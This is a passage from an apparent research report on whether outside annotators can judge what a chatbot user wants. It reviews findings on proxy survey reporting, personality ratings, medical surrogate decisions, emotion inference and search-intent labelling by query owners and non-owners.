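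The same reasoning could explain why couples agreed very little about reading books and missing work through illness over a recent period (correlations of 0.14 and 0.17) but a great deal over a longer, more distant one (0.84 and 0.95). Over a long period, people forget the details of their own lives and rely on a general picture, which their partner may share. If so, the high agreement might only mean that both make the same mistakes. The explanation is incomplete, however, because couples should then have agreed even better about what a person usually does, and they didn't. Giving both partners the same kind of cue, such as asking whether the person is the type who is often late, didn't reliably bring their answers closer either.

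When people know little about the person they are describing, they take hints from the questionnaire. They tend to assume, for example, that the middle of a scale is normal. Schwarz and Wellens asked about weekly television viewing, giving some people a scale that ended at "more than 10 hours" and others a scale that started at "up to 10 hours." The higher scale raised the share who reported more than 10 hours by 24 percentage points for themselves and 26 for their partners. In an earlier study with about 25 students per group, the scale had more influence when students knew less about the person. A similar change added 32 points when they described themselves, 37 when they described a friend and 58 when they described a "typical undergraduate."

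### Which questions proxies answer well

If this account is right, proxies should be most accurate about things that other people can see. Todorov and Kirchner (2000) tested this in *Bias in proxies' reports of disability* by asking ordinary people to rate how observable various disabilities were and how much each affected dealings with others. These ratings explained more than 60% of the variation in the gap between self-reports and proxy reports, with smaller gaps for the more noticeable disabilities. Proxies also underreported disability among adults under 65 and overreported it among older people, possibly because they relied on what they expect at each age. Because people who get a proxy may differ from those who don't, Todorov and Kirchner also compared people who had all reported the same disability themselves in one round of the survey, some of whom had a proxy in the other round,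 and found a similar result.

Agreement also depends on the form of the question. Katz, Luck and Fulton (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies to Examine the Feasibility*, interviewed 35 pairs of people who lived together. Depending on the question, pairs gave the same answer 36% to 100% of the time on yes/no questions, 23% to 55% on rating scales, and 21% to 30% on questions that asked for a number. Some of this difference is due to chance, since two people who guess at random match half the time on a yes/no question and much less often on a scale. But pairs matched less than half the time even on a yes/no question about looking at health records online, which is easy to do in private. They agreed most often about email and texting.

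Regular habits are also easier to report than irregular ones. In the roommate experiment, people who gave an estimate were more accurate about regular behaviors and about roommates they were close to. Neither advantage appeared when people had to count occasions. A close friend may know that someone snacks twice a day without remembering any particular snack.

These patterns vary between groups, so a single accuracy figure for all proxies would hide differences. *Proxy Reporting In Education Surveys* (Wittrock, Kimmel and colleagues, 2017) found that agreement between parents and students in Qatar depended on the student's grade level and marks and on the parent's education. The effect of the parent's education differed between immigrant and other families.

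### From household proxies to annotators

Being close to someone matters less to accurate reporting than one might expect. In the study by Katz and colleagues, unrelated housemates matched slightly more often than relatives did. In the Medicare survey, reports from unrelated proxies differed from self-reports about as much as spouses' reports did. So a wife's failure to report her husband's habits accurately doesn't show that a stranger who has only read his prompt can't know what he wants.

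Neighbors can also report people's race and Hispanic origin accurately. When nobody at an address answers the US census, an official may ask a neighbor, building manager or similar person about the residents. In *An outside view*, Porter, Liebler and Noon (2015) linked the records of 3.7 million people who were described this way in one census and by their own household in the census ten years earlier or later. The two reports of race and Hispanic origin matched for about 90% of them. Some mismatches weren't errors, because people sometimes change how they describe themselves.

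What these outsiders had in common was access to the relevant information. A housemate sees who is always texting, and even the census neighbors knew the person's first and last name. An annotator usually has much less:

| Basis for the answer | Someone in the household | An annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Has watched the person over time | Sees the prompt and any earlier messages |
| Conversation | Remembers what the person has said | Knows only what the person typed |
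| Impression of the person | Has formed it over months or years | Guesses it from the wording |
| Own habits and tastes | Can adjust for known differences | Doesn't know what to adjust for |

If someone asks whether coffee is good for you, his wife may have seen his blood pressure pills in the bathroom, but an annotator has only the question. When a prompt asks for fewer than 100 words, the annotator can see that as clearly as its author can and, unlike a household proxy, doesn't have to remember anything. The survey evidence therefore suggests that annotators will do well when the prompt states what matters and badly when the author left it out.

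Porter and colleagues found that when a neighbor's report didn't match, it was often consistent with the racial makeup of the neighborhood. Matches were also much less common for small groups, such as American Indians and people of more than one race. An annotator who knows nothing about a prompt's author will probably fill the gap in a similar way, by imagining a typical user. That works for typical users but fails for unusual ones, and adding more annotators doesn't fix it.

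The television scales suggest that strangers will be more easily swayed than the people who wrote the prompts by the design of a rating scale or the examples in the instructions. Ratings from an annotator who pictures the same kind of user for every answer may also look very consistent, as the spouses' political ratings did. These are predictions from survey research, and none of these studies tested them on chatbot answers.

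Moore's finding that self-reporters were only a little better than proxies is much less likely to carry over. Moore's respondents had to recall payments from up to four months earlier, and apparently many didn't try. Someone who has just typed a question still has the need in mind and the answers in front of them, so their advantage over an outsider should be larger. That advantage could shrink if a project waits weeks before asking authors to judge, because an author may have to reread the prompt and work out what they wanted, much as an annotator does. The two might then agree more, but that wouldn't show that the annotator had understood the original need.

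Annotation has a problem similar to that of who gets a proxy, because users who volunteer ratings may ask different questions from users who don't. If a project compares volunteers' ratings of their own chats with annotators' ratings of other people's chats, any difference could come from the judges, the prompts or both. Having volunteers and annotators rate the same answers avoids this.

Reports about other people can sometimes be checked against records, such as a government agency's record of whether it sent someone a payment. No outside record shows which answer a person would have preferred, so an annotator's guess can only be compared with the prompt writer's own judgment. Guessing another person's choice may also be a different skill from reporting how often they watch television.

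## How accurately people judge others' feelings, traits and choices

Annotators have to guess which answer a user would prefer, because preferences can't be observed directly. Psychologists have long studied similar guesses by asking people to rate someone else's personality and comparing the result with that person's own rating. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) is a meta-analysis of this research, covering 44,178 people in 263 separate samples. Some raters were relatives or friends, while others were strangers who had only watched a short video of the person or read something that person had written.

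The table shows the correlation between people's self-ratings and one other person's ratings of them on each of the five broad traits that most personality research uses. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean the two ratings were unrelated.

| Trait | Strangers | Work colleagues | Friends | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (outgoing, energetic) | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
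| Conscientiousness (orderly, dependable) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Openness (drawn to ideas and art) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness (kind, easy to like) | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Emotional stability (few worries or self-doubts) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Strangers judge extraversion best, which shows in how people talk and act. They can tell almost nothing about emotional stability, which is mostly a matter of private worries. The correlation for that trait is 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Friends and relatives judge it much better, probably because people tell them about their worries.

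Colleagues judge a person's extraversion and emotional stability only slightly more accurately than strangers do, even though they may spend every working day with that person. Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters more than frequent contact. Closeness also seems to matter more for judging traits than it did for judging facts such as whether a housemate sends texts.

Agreeableness is a partial exception, since even relatives' ratings match self-ratings less well on it than on any other trait. Connelly and Ones suggest that a rater's view of how likable someone is depends partly on how much the rater likes them.

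### Strangers agree with each other more than with the person

The same meta-analysis shows that agreement between outsiders can be misleading. When two strangers rated the same person's emotional stability, their ratings correlated at 0.23, almost three times the correlation between a stranger's rating and the person's own. The two correlations were 0.27 and 0.09 for agreeableness, and 0.40 and 0.22 for extraversion. The strangers had usually seen the same small sample of behavior, and they may have shared stereotypes about it.

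Adding more strangers helps only up to a point, because even a very large panel lacks any information that none of its members has. Connelly and Ones estimated how well the average of an unlimited number of raters would match the self-rating. For emotional stability, the estimate was 0.22 for strangers and 0.80 for family members. These estimates are rough because they depend on several statistical corrections, including one for day-to-day changes in the self-ratings.

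Strangers who read a person's writing or chatted with them online agreed with each other least. Their ratings of emotional stability correlated at 0.09, compared with 0.32 for strangers who saw and heard the person behaving naturally. The 0.09 figure comes from only four samples totaling 243 people. But strangers' ratings matched people's self-ratings about equally poorly, whichever kind of information the strangers had.

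Other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance considerably better than self-ratings did. An outsider may well be the better judge of whether someone is hardworking enough to do well in a job, but that doesn't make the outsider a better judge of what the person wants.

### Equal averages can hide disagreement

*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples and 33,033 people, found almost no sign that people rate themselves more favorably than others rate them. On average, self-ratings and other people's ratings differed by just about 0.04 standard deviations. Only strangers' average ratings differed moderately from self-ratings, apparently because people are critical of those they don't know.

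This is compatible with the modest correlations in the table. If three people rate their own talkativeness as 1, 3 and 5, and their friends rate them as 5, 3 and 1, both sets of ratings average 3, but the friends rate the quietest person as the most talkative. Similarly, couples' estimates of each other's browsing in the vacation experiment were about right on average but poor for individuals.

Similarly, users and annotators may both give a chatbot's answers an average of 4 out of 5 even if the annotators can't tell which answers the users liked. Matching averages are more useful to a project that only wants an overall score for each system, provided that the averages match for every system it compares.

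### Choosing medical treatment for someone else

Medicine has a closer parallel to the annotator's task. When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a spouse or other close relative, to decide instead. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, even if the surrogate would choose differently.

Unconscious patients can't say whether a surrogate chose what they would have wanted, so most researchers use hypothetical cases, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains. They describe an illness to someone who can still answer, ask which treatments that person would want, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates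 and 19,526 predictions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than others.

Later research has found similar results, with a lot of variation. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies relevant to dementia and found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. In *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, Spalding (2021) reviewed 25 studies and also judged agreement to be poor, but warned that the methods varied in quality and that the results might not generalize.

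One of the largest studies looked at ordinary couples instead of hospital patients. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) used a survey of 2,750 married couples in their mid-60s, nearly all of them white. Participants imagined that their spouse had a serious illness with very little chance of survival, and said whether the spouse would want to continue all treatment or stop it. They were wrong 13% of the time when the illness impaired the spouse's mind and 26% of the time when it left the mind intact but caused severe, constant pain. These rates exclude people who said they didn't know.

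#### How good is 68%?

When most patients want the same thing, raw agreement makes surrogates look better at judging individual patients than they are, so 68% on a question with two possible answers is less impressive than a comparison with a coin toss suggests. A study of hypothetical strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how much this can matter. Across its 200 pairs, the surrogates' overall accuracy was 76.5%.

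In a scenario offering a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' answers correctly. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" for everyone would have done slightly better. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, surrogates were right 74% of the time, and saying "no" for everyone would have been right 78.5% of the time.

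*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland thought their partners wanted for medical treatment with the partners' own answers. About 95% of the participants would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover, but only 81% correctly said what their partner wanted. Most of the rest said they didn't know or gave the wrong answer about this widely shared wish.

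Partners were least accurate on matters where people differ. When asked how important it was to their partner to choose where to die, 42% were wrong about whether it was important at all. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but confidence only weakly predicted accuracy. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, those who said "very well" got only 0.66 more answers right out of 11 than those who said they knew little.

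Meier and colleagues also cite evidence that surrogates tend to choose more aggressive treatment than patients want. In the clinical trial scenario, however, surrogates erred more often toward refusing. They turned down the trial for 34 of the 43 patients who would have joined, and accepted it for 18 of the 157 who would have refused. The direction of the error seems to depend on the decision, so correcting every prediction by the same amount would be unsafe.

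#### Does talking about it help?

Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were no more accurate. The studies that Clayton and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. In one with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had talked about end-of-life care in detail. Among the Wisconsin couples whom Moorman and colleagues studied, discussion made people less likely to say they didn't know, but it didn't reduce their chance of being wrong.

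A conversation may not cover the situation that later comes up. Someone can tell their husband that they "wouldn't want to be a vegetable" without mentioning severe pain. A surrogate may also picture the illness wrongly. In a study of 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The study is far too small to settle anything, but it suggests that some errors come from misunderstanding the situation and would occur however well the surrogate knew the patient.

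### When judges report their own preference

People who don't know what someone else wants often guess from what they would want themselves, which psychologists call projection. Moorman and colleagues found it in the couples they studied, whose predictions followed both their own wishes and their spouse's. They also cite earlier studies in which surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' preferences did.

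Moorman and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may assume that someone close to them is like them, which is often true. Or they may start with what they would want themselves and then adjust for how the other person differs. In that case, any mistake about their own reaction carries over to their judgment of the other person. Healthy people, for example, are bad at imagining what they would want in constant pain.

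Telling people to set their own wishes aside may not be enough. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, found that 62.5% of the 144 surrogates who wrongly predicted whether a seriously ill patient wanted resuscitation had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. The figure was 88.4% among the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain. With only two options, roughly half of the mistakes might match the surrogate's wishes by chance, so the first result is fairly weak evidence that surrogates project their own wishes onto patients, while the second is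 strong evidence. Neither result can show whether projection does more harm than good, because the study left out correct predictions.

#### When projection helps

A person's own preference is some evidence of what similar people prefer. A judge who knows nothing else can reasonably use it, although the standard view, as Hoch (1987) describes it in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, is that people rely too heavily on their own attitudes when predicting others'.

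Suppose that 80% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and that annotators have the same mix of tastes. An annotator who simply reports their own preference will match a randomly chosen user when both prefer A (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time) or both prefer B (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. In general, if a share p of people prefer A, the match rate is

p² + (1 − p)²

Projection does better than tossing a coin, which would match 50% of the time. An annotator who knew that most people prefer A, and always chose it, would do better still, matching 80% of the time. If users were evenly split, projection would match only 50% of the time.

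Projection mostly benefits people with common tastes. Annotators who project will match 80% of the users who prefer A but only 20% of those who prefer B. The person with high blood pressure who asked about coffee probably prefers B. Projection would work well for that person only if the annotators also had high blood pressure or wanted the same answer for some other reason.

Kappa only partly exposes the problem. On this single pair of answers, it would be zero, because 68% is the agreement that chance predicts. But suppose a project has many prompts, and 80% of people prefer the first answer on half of them and the second answer on the other half. Annotators who project still match users 68% of the time, but chance agreement falls to 50%, so kappa rises to (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. The annotators would get that score by sharing the public's taste, without learning anything about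 the individual users.

### Reading strangers' emotions from text

Annotators usually have only some text to go on, whereas surrogates have often known the patient for years. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what strangers can infer from text alone. They recruited 123 US social media users, who submitted a total of 729 of their own posts from the past year. For each post, the users selected every emotion they believed they had expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral."

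Six other people then tried to identify the author's emotions from a screenshot of each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the main comparison, the researchers took a majority vote within each group of judges.

The votes were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's labels that the author also chose) and recall (the share of the author's labels that the judge also chose).

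F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One author, for example, introduced a pet dove called Toki and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism. If an annotator chose joy and excitement, one of their two labels would be right (precision 0.50) and they would have found one of the author's three (recall 0.33), giving an F1 of 0.40. F1 ranges from 0, when the annotator finds none of the author's emotions, to 1, when their labels match exactly.

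The researchers calculated these scores separately for each emotion, across all the posts, and then averaged them. This average, called macro F1, gives a rare emotion such as grief as much weight as a common one.

| Judges | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

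The models' advantage came from recall. They found many more of the emotions that authors had chosen than the similar annotators did, and they were right about as often when they named one. Newer models have replaced all five, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's models would do.

The voting rule may explain part of the humans' low recall. With three annotators and 28 options, an emotion counted only if at least two people ticked it, and sometimes no emotion would have had two votes. On at least half of the posts, the majority vote among dissimilar annotators included none of the author's emotions. When the researchers scored annotators individually, similar annotators averaged an F1 of 0.30 and dissimilar ones 0.28, a statistically significant but very small difference. The study was too small to show which of age, gender or race mattered most. Telling the models the author's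 age, gender and race also made little practical difference.

#### Do 28 categories make the result look worse?

Having many similar options almost certainly lowers annotators' measured accuracy. An annotator who chooses joy when the author chose excitement has understood the post fairly well, but is still marked wrong. In Meier and colleagues' study of Swiss couples, partners got an average of 5.1 of 11 questions right when they had to pick the exact point on a four-point scale of importance, and 8.6 when they only had to be on the correct side of the line between important and unimportant. Some of that improvement comes from easier guessing.

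A long list of labels also makes chance matches rare. If an author and an annotator each picked two of the 28 labels at random, their expected F1 would be only about 0.07. The actual F1 of 0.32 is well above that, so the annotators clearly learned something from the posts.

But kappa was still low. The researchers calculated it for each emotion as a yes-or-no question, and it ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both humans and models. The median across emotions was 0.28 for similar annotators, 0.24 for dissimilar ones and 0.32 for models. Merging joy with excitement would probably raise these figures. But many authors called a post neutral even though its wording seemed emotional, and merging similar emotions wouldn't fix those mismatches.

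Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the authors' own labels. The researchers noticed some that looked spurious, mostly on posts where judges and authors disagreed badly, but kept them because nobody else could verify what the author felt. Authors didn't label their posts a second time, so it isn't clear how consistently they would have chosen among so many similar options.

Judges were much more accurate when authors had put their feelings into words. They did almost perfectly on posts that contained the word "happy" or thanked someone, and badly on posts like the one about the dove, which gave few clues to the author's feelings. Many of the hardest posts were replies in Reddit discussions, which the judges saw without the rest of the conversation.

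People writing prompts want a useful answer, so they have more reason to be explicit than people posting about a pet. Annotators may therefore be better at recognizing what a user is asking for than at recognizing emotions. Predicting which of two answers the user will like is probably harder, because users write their prompts before seeing either answer.

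## What search engines learned by asking the searcher

A web search query is a very short prompt. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) reports that 70% of the 12 million queries in a log Microsoft released in 2006 were one or two words long. Search companies usually test their engines by taking queries from such logs and paying outsiders to rate the results. The outsiders can't ask the searcher anything, so search researchers faced the annotator's problem long before chatbot researchers did. They have tested how well outsiders work out what a searcher was asking for and how well they pick the results that searcher would prefer.

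People with very different needs can use the same one- or two-word query. In *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz asked 15 people to rate how relevant search results were to them personally and to write down what they were looking for. Someone who had typed "rice" wanted Rice University. Those who picked "cancer" from a list of queries were looking for topics ranging from cancer treatments to the star sign.

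Writing the goal down helped only a little. Three people described their goal for the query "Microsoft" in nearly the same words, as information about the company, but they all gave the same rating to only one of the 50 results, Microsoft's home page. Their average agreement was 62%, compared with 56% for all the queries that more than one person rated. Some of the disagreement may come from how strict each person was, but people also leave things out of their descriptions. *Potential for Personalization* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, 2010), a larger follow-up, mentions a searcher who expanded "trailblazer" to "Information about the Chevrolet TrailBlazer". That rules out the basketball team but doesn't show whether the person wanted prices or safety ratings.

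### Guessing what the searcher wanted

The best-known way to sort queries by purpose comes from Broder's *A taxonomy of web search*, which uses data from the early search engine AltaVista. A navigational query is meant to reach a particular website, an informational query to find something out, and a transactional query to do something online, such as shopping or downloading a file. Broder warned that inferring intent from a query is "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess." Researchers still inferred it, and often used guesses by people other than the searchers to train programs that classify queries.

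Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013) tested how good the guesses are in *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments* by having searchers and outsiders label the same queries. Eleven academic colleagues of the researchers installed a browser plugin that recorded their Google searches. From time to time they filled in a form about their queries from the past 48 hours, skipping any they wanted to keep private. They labeled 605 queries, including 135 duplicates. Four of the researchers then filled in the same form as outsiders, with at least two labeling each query.

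The table gives Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs of people. The questions are shortened from the form that Sappelli and colleagues describe.

| Label | Question on the form | Outsiders with each other | Outsiders with the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | What is the query about? | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Action type | Is the goal to find information, do something online or reach a particular site? | 0.29 | 0.09 |
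| Form of result | Should the result be text, an image, a video or a map? | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Source authority | How important is it that the result is trustworthy? | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Time sensitivity | Does it relate to a specific moment? | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Location | Is it about a specific place? | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | Is the goal one fact or general information? | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Outsiders did best on topic and location, which often show in the words of a query. They did very badly on specificity, which can be hard to judge from a query's length. Of the queries that searchers marked as highly specific, 56% had only one or two words.

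Outsiders could be right about the action type of most queries and still have a kappa of only 0.09, because searchers marked 546 of the 605 queries as informational. An outsider who always chose "informational" would have been right about 90% of the time. The low kappa means that outsiders could hardly tell which queries were the exceptions.

#### Why outsiders agree with each other more than with the searcher

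On six of the seven questions, outsiders agreed with each other more than with the searcher. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree with each other less than with the searcher. Suppose a question has two equally common answers, and each outsider independently matches the searcher 80% of the time. Two outsiders will then match each other only 68% of the time. Kappa is 0.60 between each outsider and the searcher, and 0.60 squared, or 0.36, between the two outsiders.

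If the searchers had labeled time sensitivity accurately and outsiders had made independent mistakes, a kappa of 0.14 with the searcher would imply a kappa of only about 0.02 between outsiders. The actual figure was 0.48, so the outsiders must have made many of the same mistakes, or the searchers' labels must have been off.

The annotators all saw the same few words, so they could easily make the same mistakes. One searcher typed "photosynthesis" and wanted a picture, but two annotators who read that word would probably both assume that the searcher wanted text. None of the 33 queries from people who wanted images contained a word like "image" or "picture," and only 2 of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive contained a word related to time.

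The other possibility is that searchers mislabeled their own queries. In the two-answer example, this would explain the figures for time sensitivity only if searchers gave the wrong answer about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That seems too high for academics labeling their own searches from the past two days. But even careful searchers could have interpreted the form differently from the outsiders. "Related to a specific moment in time" could mean that the searcher needs recent news or that the topic is a historical event. The outsiders had helped design the form, so they probably shared an understanding of such phrases that the searchers lacked. This would have raised the outsiders' agreement with each other without making them any worse at understanding searchers.

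Verberne and colleagues conclude that agreement between outsiders is a poor guide to validity. The data support this, but the individual numbers are less certain. There were only eleven searchers, and a few of them supplied most of the queries (mean 55 each, standard deviation 73). The most common topics were computers and science. The outsiders worked in the same field as at least some of the searchers, and strangers might have understood the queries less well.

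### When searchers' own labels look wrong

A German study, *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach, 2012), gives more reason to worry about searchers' labels. Crowd workers labeled 49,919 queries from the search portal T-Online, two workers per query. The researchers then invited people who typed any of these queries into the portal to take a short survey about the search they had just made, and 549 did. Searchers and crowd workers could both give a query more than one label, and they chose exactly the same labels for only 11% of the queries.

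Agreement looks better when measured on individual labels, where the percentages appear to include queries that neither side gave the label. It was 85% for local queries (those about a particular area), 62% for transactional, 60% for commercial and 45% for navigational. Searchers called only 7% of the queries local, and crowd workers called between 4% and 9% local, depending on whether one worker or both had to choose the label. People labeling at random at those rates would agree 85% to 90% of the time. For navigational queries, chance alone would produce 41% to 44% agreement, only slightly below the actual 45%.

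In this study, the searchers made some obvious mistakes. Some typed an address such as "Facebook.com" but didn't say that they wanted to reach a specific website they already knew. Others described their searches in general instead of the one they had just made. Lewandowski and colleagues checked the responses for signs of such mistakes and found at least one sign in about three quarters of them. When they ignored the sign based on free-text answers, 260 of the 549 responses (47%) were plausible. They concluded that neither crowd workers nor searchers had produced satisfactory labels.

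Their plausibility check is fair for "Facebook.com" but less fair for some other queries. For example, they counted an answer as implausible if someone searched for "eBay" and didn't say they might want to buy something, though that person could have been selling. The check relies on the words of the query, which is all the crowd workers had, so removing "implausible" answers will tend to make the remaining searchers' answers more like the crowd workers'. After the check, the share of queries that searchers called navigational rose from 35% to 56%, much closer to the crowd workers' 63%, but this doesn't show that the crowd workers were right about the searchers whose answers were removed.

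The survey also had design problems. Searchers could mark a query as local only if they had first said they were looking for a product or service, so someone looking for a nearby park couldn't mark the query as local. Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that many people didn't read the questions carefully, although the questions had worked well in a pilot test.

Crowd workers did much better at describing what most people want from a query. The researchers looked at queries for which at least 90% of clicks went to the first result, which suggests that nearly everyone wanted the same site. Both crowd workers had labeled 81% of these queries navigational, and at least one had done so for 95%. The check leaves out rare queries, because it covers only those with at least 100 clicks over 19 months. Still, it suggests that outsiders can be good at describing the typical searcher even when their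 labels are a poor guide to what a particular searcher wants.

People can know exactly what they want without knowing what "transactional" means or how a researcher would apply the term. If a project needs to know a prompt author's intent, it is probably safer to ask the author to describe it in their own words, or to choose between two concrete results, than to classify it. The largest experiment on searchers and outsiders used the choice between two results.

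### Who can pick the better results?

*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) tested whether people judge search results better when the query is their own. The researchers invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to look through their Google history and contribute a query they had issued for personal reasons. The researchers did this seven times over 19 weeks, taking at most one query per person each time, and collected 23,530 queries.

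They then ran six experiments over seven weeks, each with about 4,400 to 5,000 of the queries. An assessor saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side, in random order, and chose the side they "would prefer if [they] were the user issuing the query," or reported no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors picked at random. The screen didn't show whose query it was, so owners could recognize their own only from memory.

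In five of the experiments, the researchers built the two sets so that one was better on average, relying on the principle that Google's order is better on average than any rearrangement of it. Choosing the better set scored +1, no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse set scored −1.

| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Labels needed from owners | Labels needed from non-owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
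| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Google's 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The same ten, with two of the 2nd to 5th swapped with two of the 6th to 10th | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same list with the 21st result moved up to fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
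| 5 | Google's top ten | The top ten after removing the query's third word | 24 | 43 |

Owners had higher average scores than non-owners in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in experiments 1, 2 and 5. The differences were small. The largest was 0.049 on a scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to moving about five in every 100 judgments from "no preference" to the better set. Non-owners also preferred the better set in every experiment, so either group would have correctly identified it, given enough labels.

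The owners' advantage took different forms. In experiment 1, they chose the worse set about as often as non-owners did but were less likely to have no preference. In experiment 5, which used queries of five words or more, they chose the worse set less often than non-owners. For the query "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty," for example, the worse set came from a search without "Mastercard," and the owner presumably knew better than a stranger how much that word mattered.

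#### What an owner's label is worth

The last two columns of the table show how many labels it would take to establish that the better set really is better. More precisely, they give the smallest number for which the 95% confidence interval around the average score lies entirely above zero. If m is the average score and s is the standard deviation of the scores, the number of labels n must satisfy

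n > (1.96 × s / m)²

Because m is squared, a small improvement in the average score can save many labels when the two sets are close in quality. If s is 0.9, non-owners with an average score of 0.10 would need 312 labels, while owners with an average of 0.13 would need 185, about 41% fewer. The saving was also 41% in experiment 2, and 44% in experiment 5.

An owner's label was worth about 1.7 non-owner labels in experiment 2 and 1.8 in experiment 5, but only about 1.1 in experiment 4 and exactly one in experiment 3. If owner labels cost three times as much as non-owner labels, buying more non-owner labels would have been cheaper in all five experiments.

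The table's figures are too low to use as targets for planning a study. A new experiment with that many labels would reach significance only about half the time, because its average score could easily come out a little lower. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, it would need roughly twice as many labels from either group, so the ratio between the two label counts would stay the same.

These calculations also assume that outsiders lean in the right direction, which they may not have done in the sixth experiment.

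#### The sixth experiment

In experiment 6, Chouldechova and Mease tested a real change to Google's search algorithm that the company was investigating, so nobody knew in advance which set of results was better. The change had puzzled the company because human assessors had judged it fairly negatively in earlier tests, while measurements of real users' behavior in live traffic were much more neutral. In the new experiment, non-owners again judged the change negatively, while owners were roughly neutral, in line with the live traffic measurements. The difference was statistically significant.

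If the live traffic was right, the non-owners' error was systematic, and more labels wouldn't have fixed it. Experiments 1 to 5 showed no sign of such an error. The report of experiment 6 is hard to evaluate because Chouldechova and Mease don't say what the change was or give the live traffic data, and they admit that they can't make the argument convincing without them. The case was also unusual, and it interested them because several evaluation methods that normally agreed had contradicted each other. The experiment shows that owners and non-owners can differ about a real product decision, but not how often they do.

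Judges who disagree about individual pages probably still rank search engines in much the same order most of the time. Search researchers have often found this, and *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) found it when new annotators relabeled a standard test collection.

### Testing owners without assuming they are right

Most comparisons of insiders and outsiders, including the one by Verberne and colleagues, treat the insider's answer as correct and count any difference as the outsider's error. In their first five experiments, Chouldechova and Mease instead scored both groups against the way they had built the two sets, so owners could have scored lower than non-owners. The two groups also judged the same queries, and the same people acted as owners of some queries and non-owners of others. A difference in skill between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

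The standard is weak because the "better" set was better only on average. Google's ranking has to suit everyone who types a query. Teevan and colleagues found that for eight of the ten queries that several people had rated, the search engine's order was closer to the best order for the group than to the best order for each individual. An owner with an unusual need might correctly prefer the "worse" set and lose a point, while a non-owner who pictured a typical user would score well on the same query. The experiments may therefore understate how much better owners are than non-owners at judging what the owners need.

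Memory could instead have helped owners. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better set was Google's actual top ten, which owners had probably seen when they first searched, so they might have preferred it because it looked familiar. The researchers designed experiment 1 to rule this out. Both of its sets differed from Google's normal results in every position except the first, and owners still did significantly better. Experiment 3 also counts against a strong effect of familiarity, since owners gained almost nothing there.

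A subtler effect of memory is harder to rule out. Some owners were judging queries that were weeks or months old, and they may have remembered which page had finally answered their question. A person reading a chatbot's answer for the first time doesn't have that hindsight. But some owners had probably forgotten the query or no longer cared about the answer, which would have made them judge more like outsiders.

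#### Volunteered queries and missing judgments

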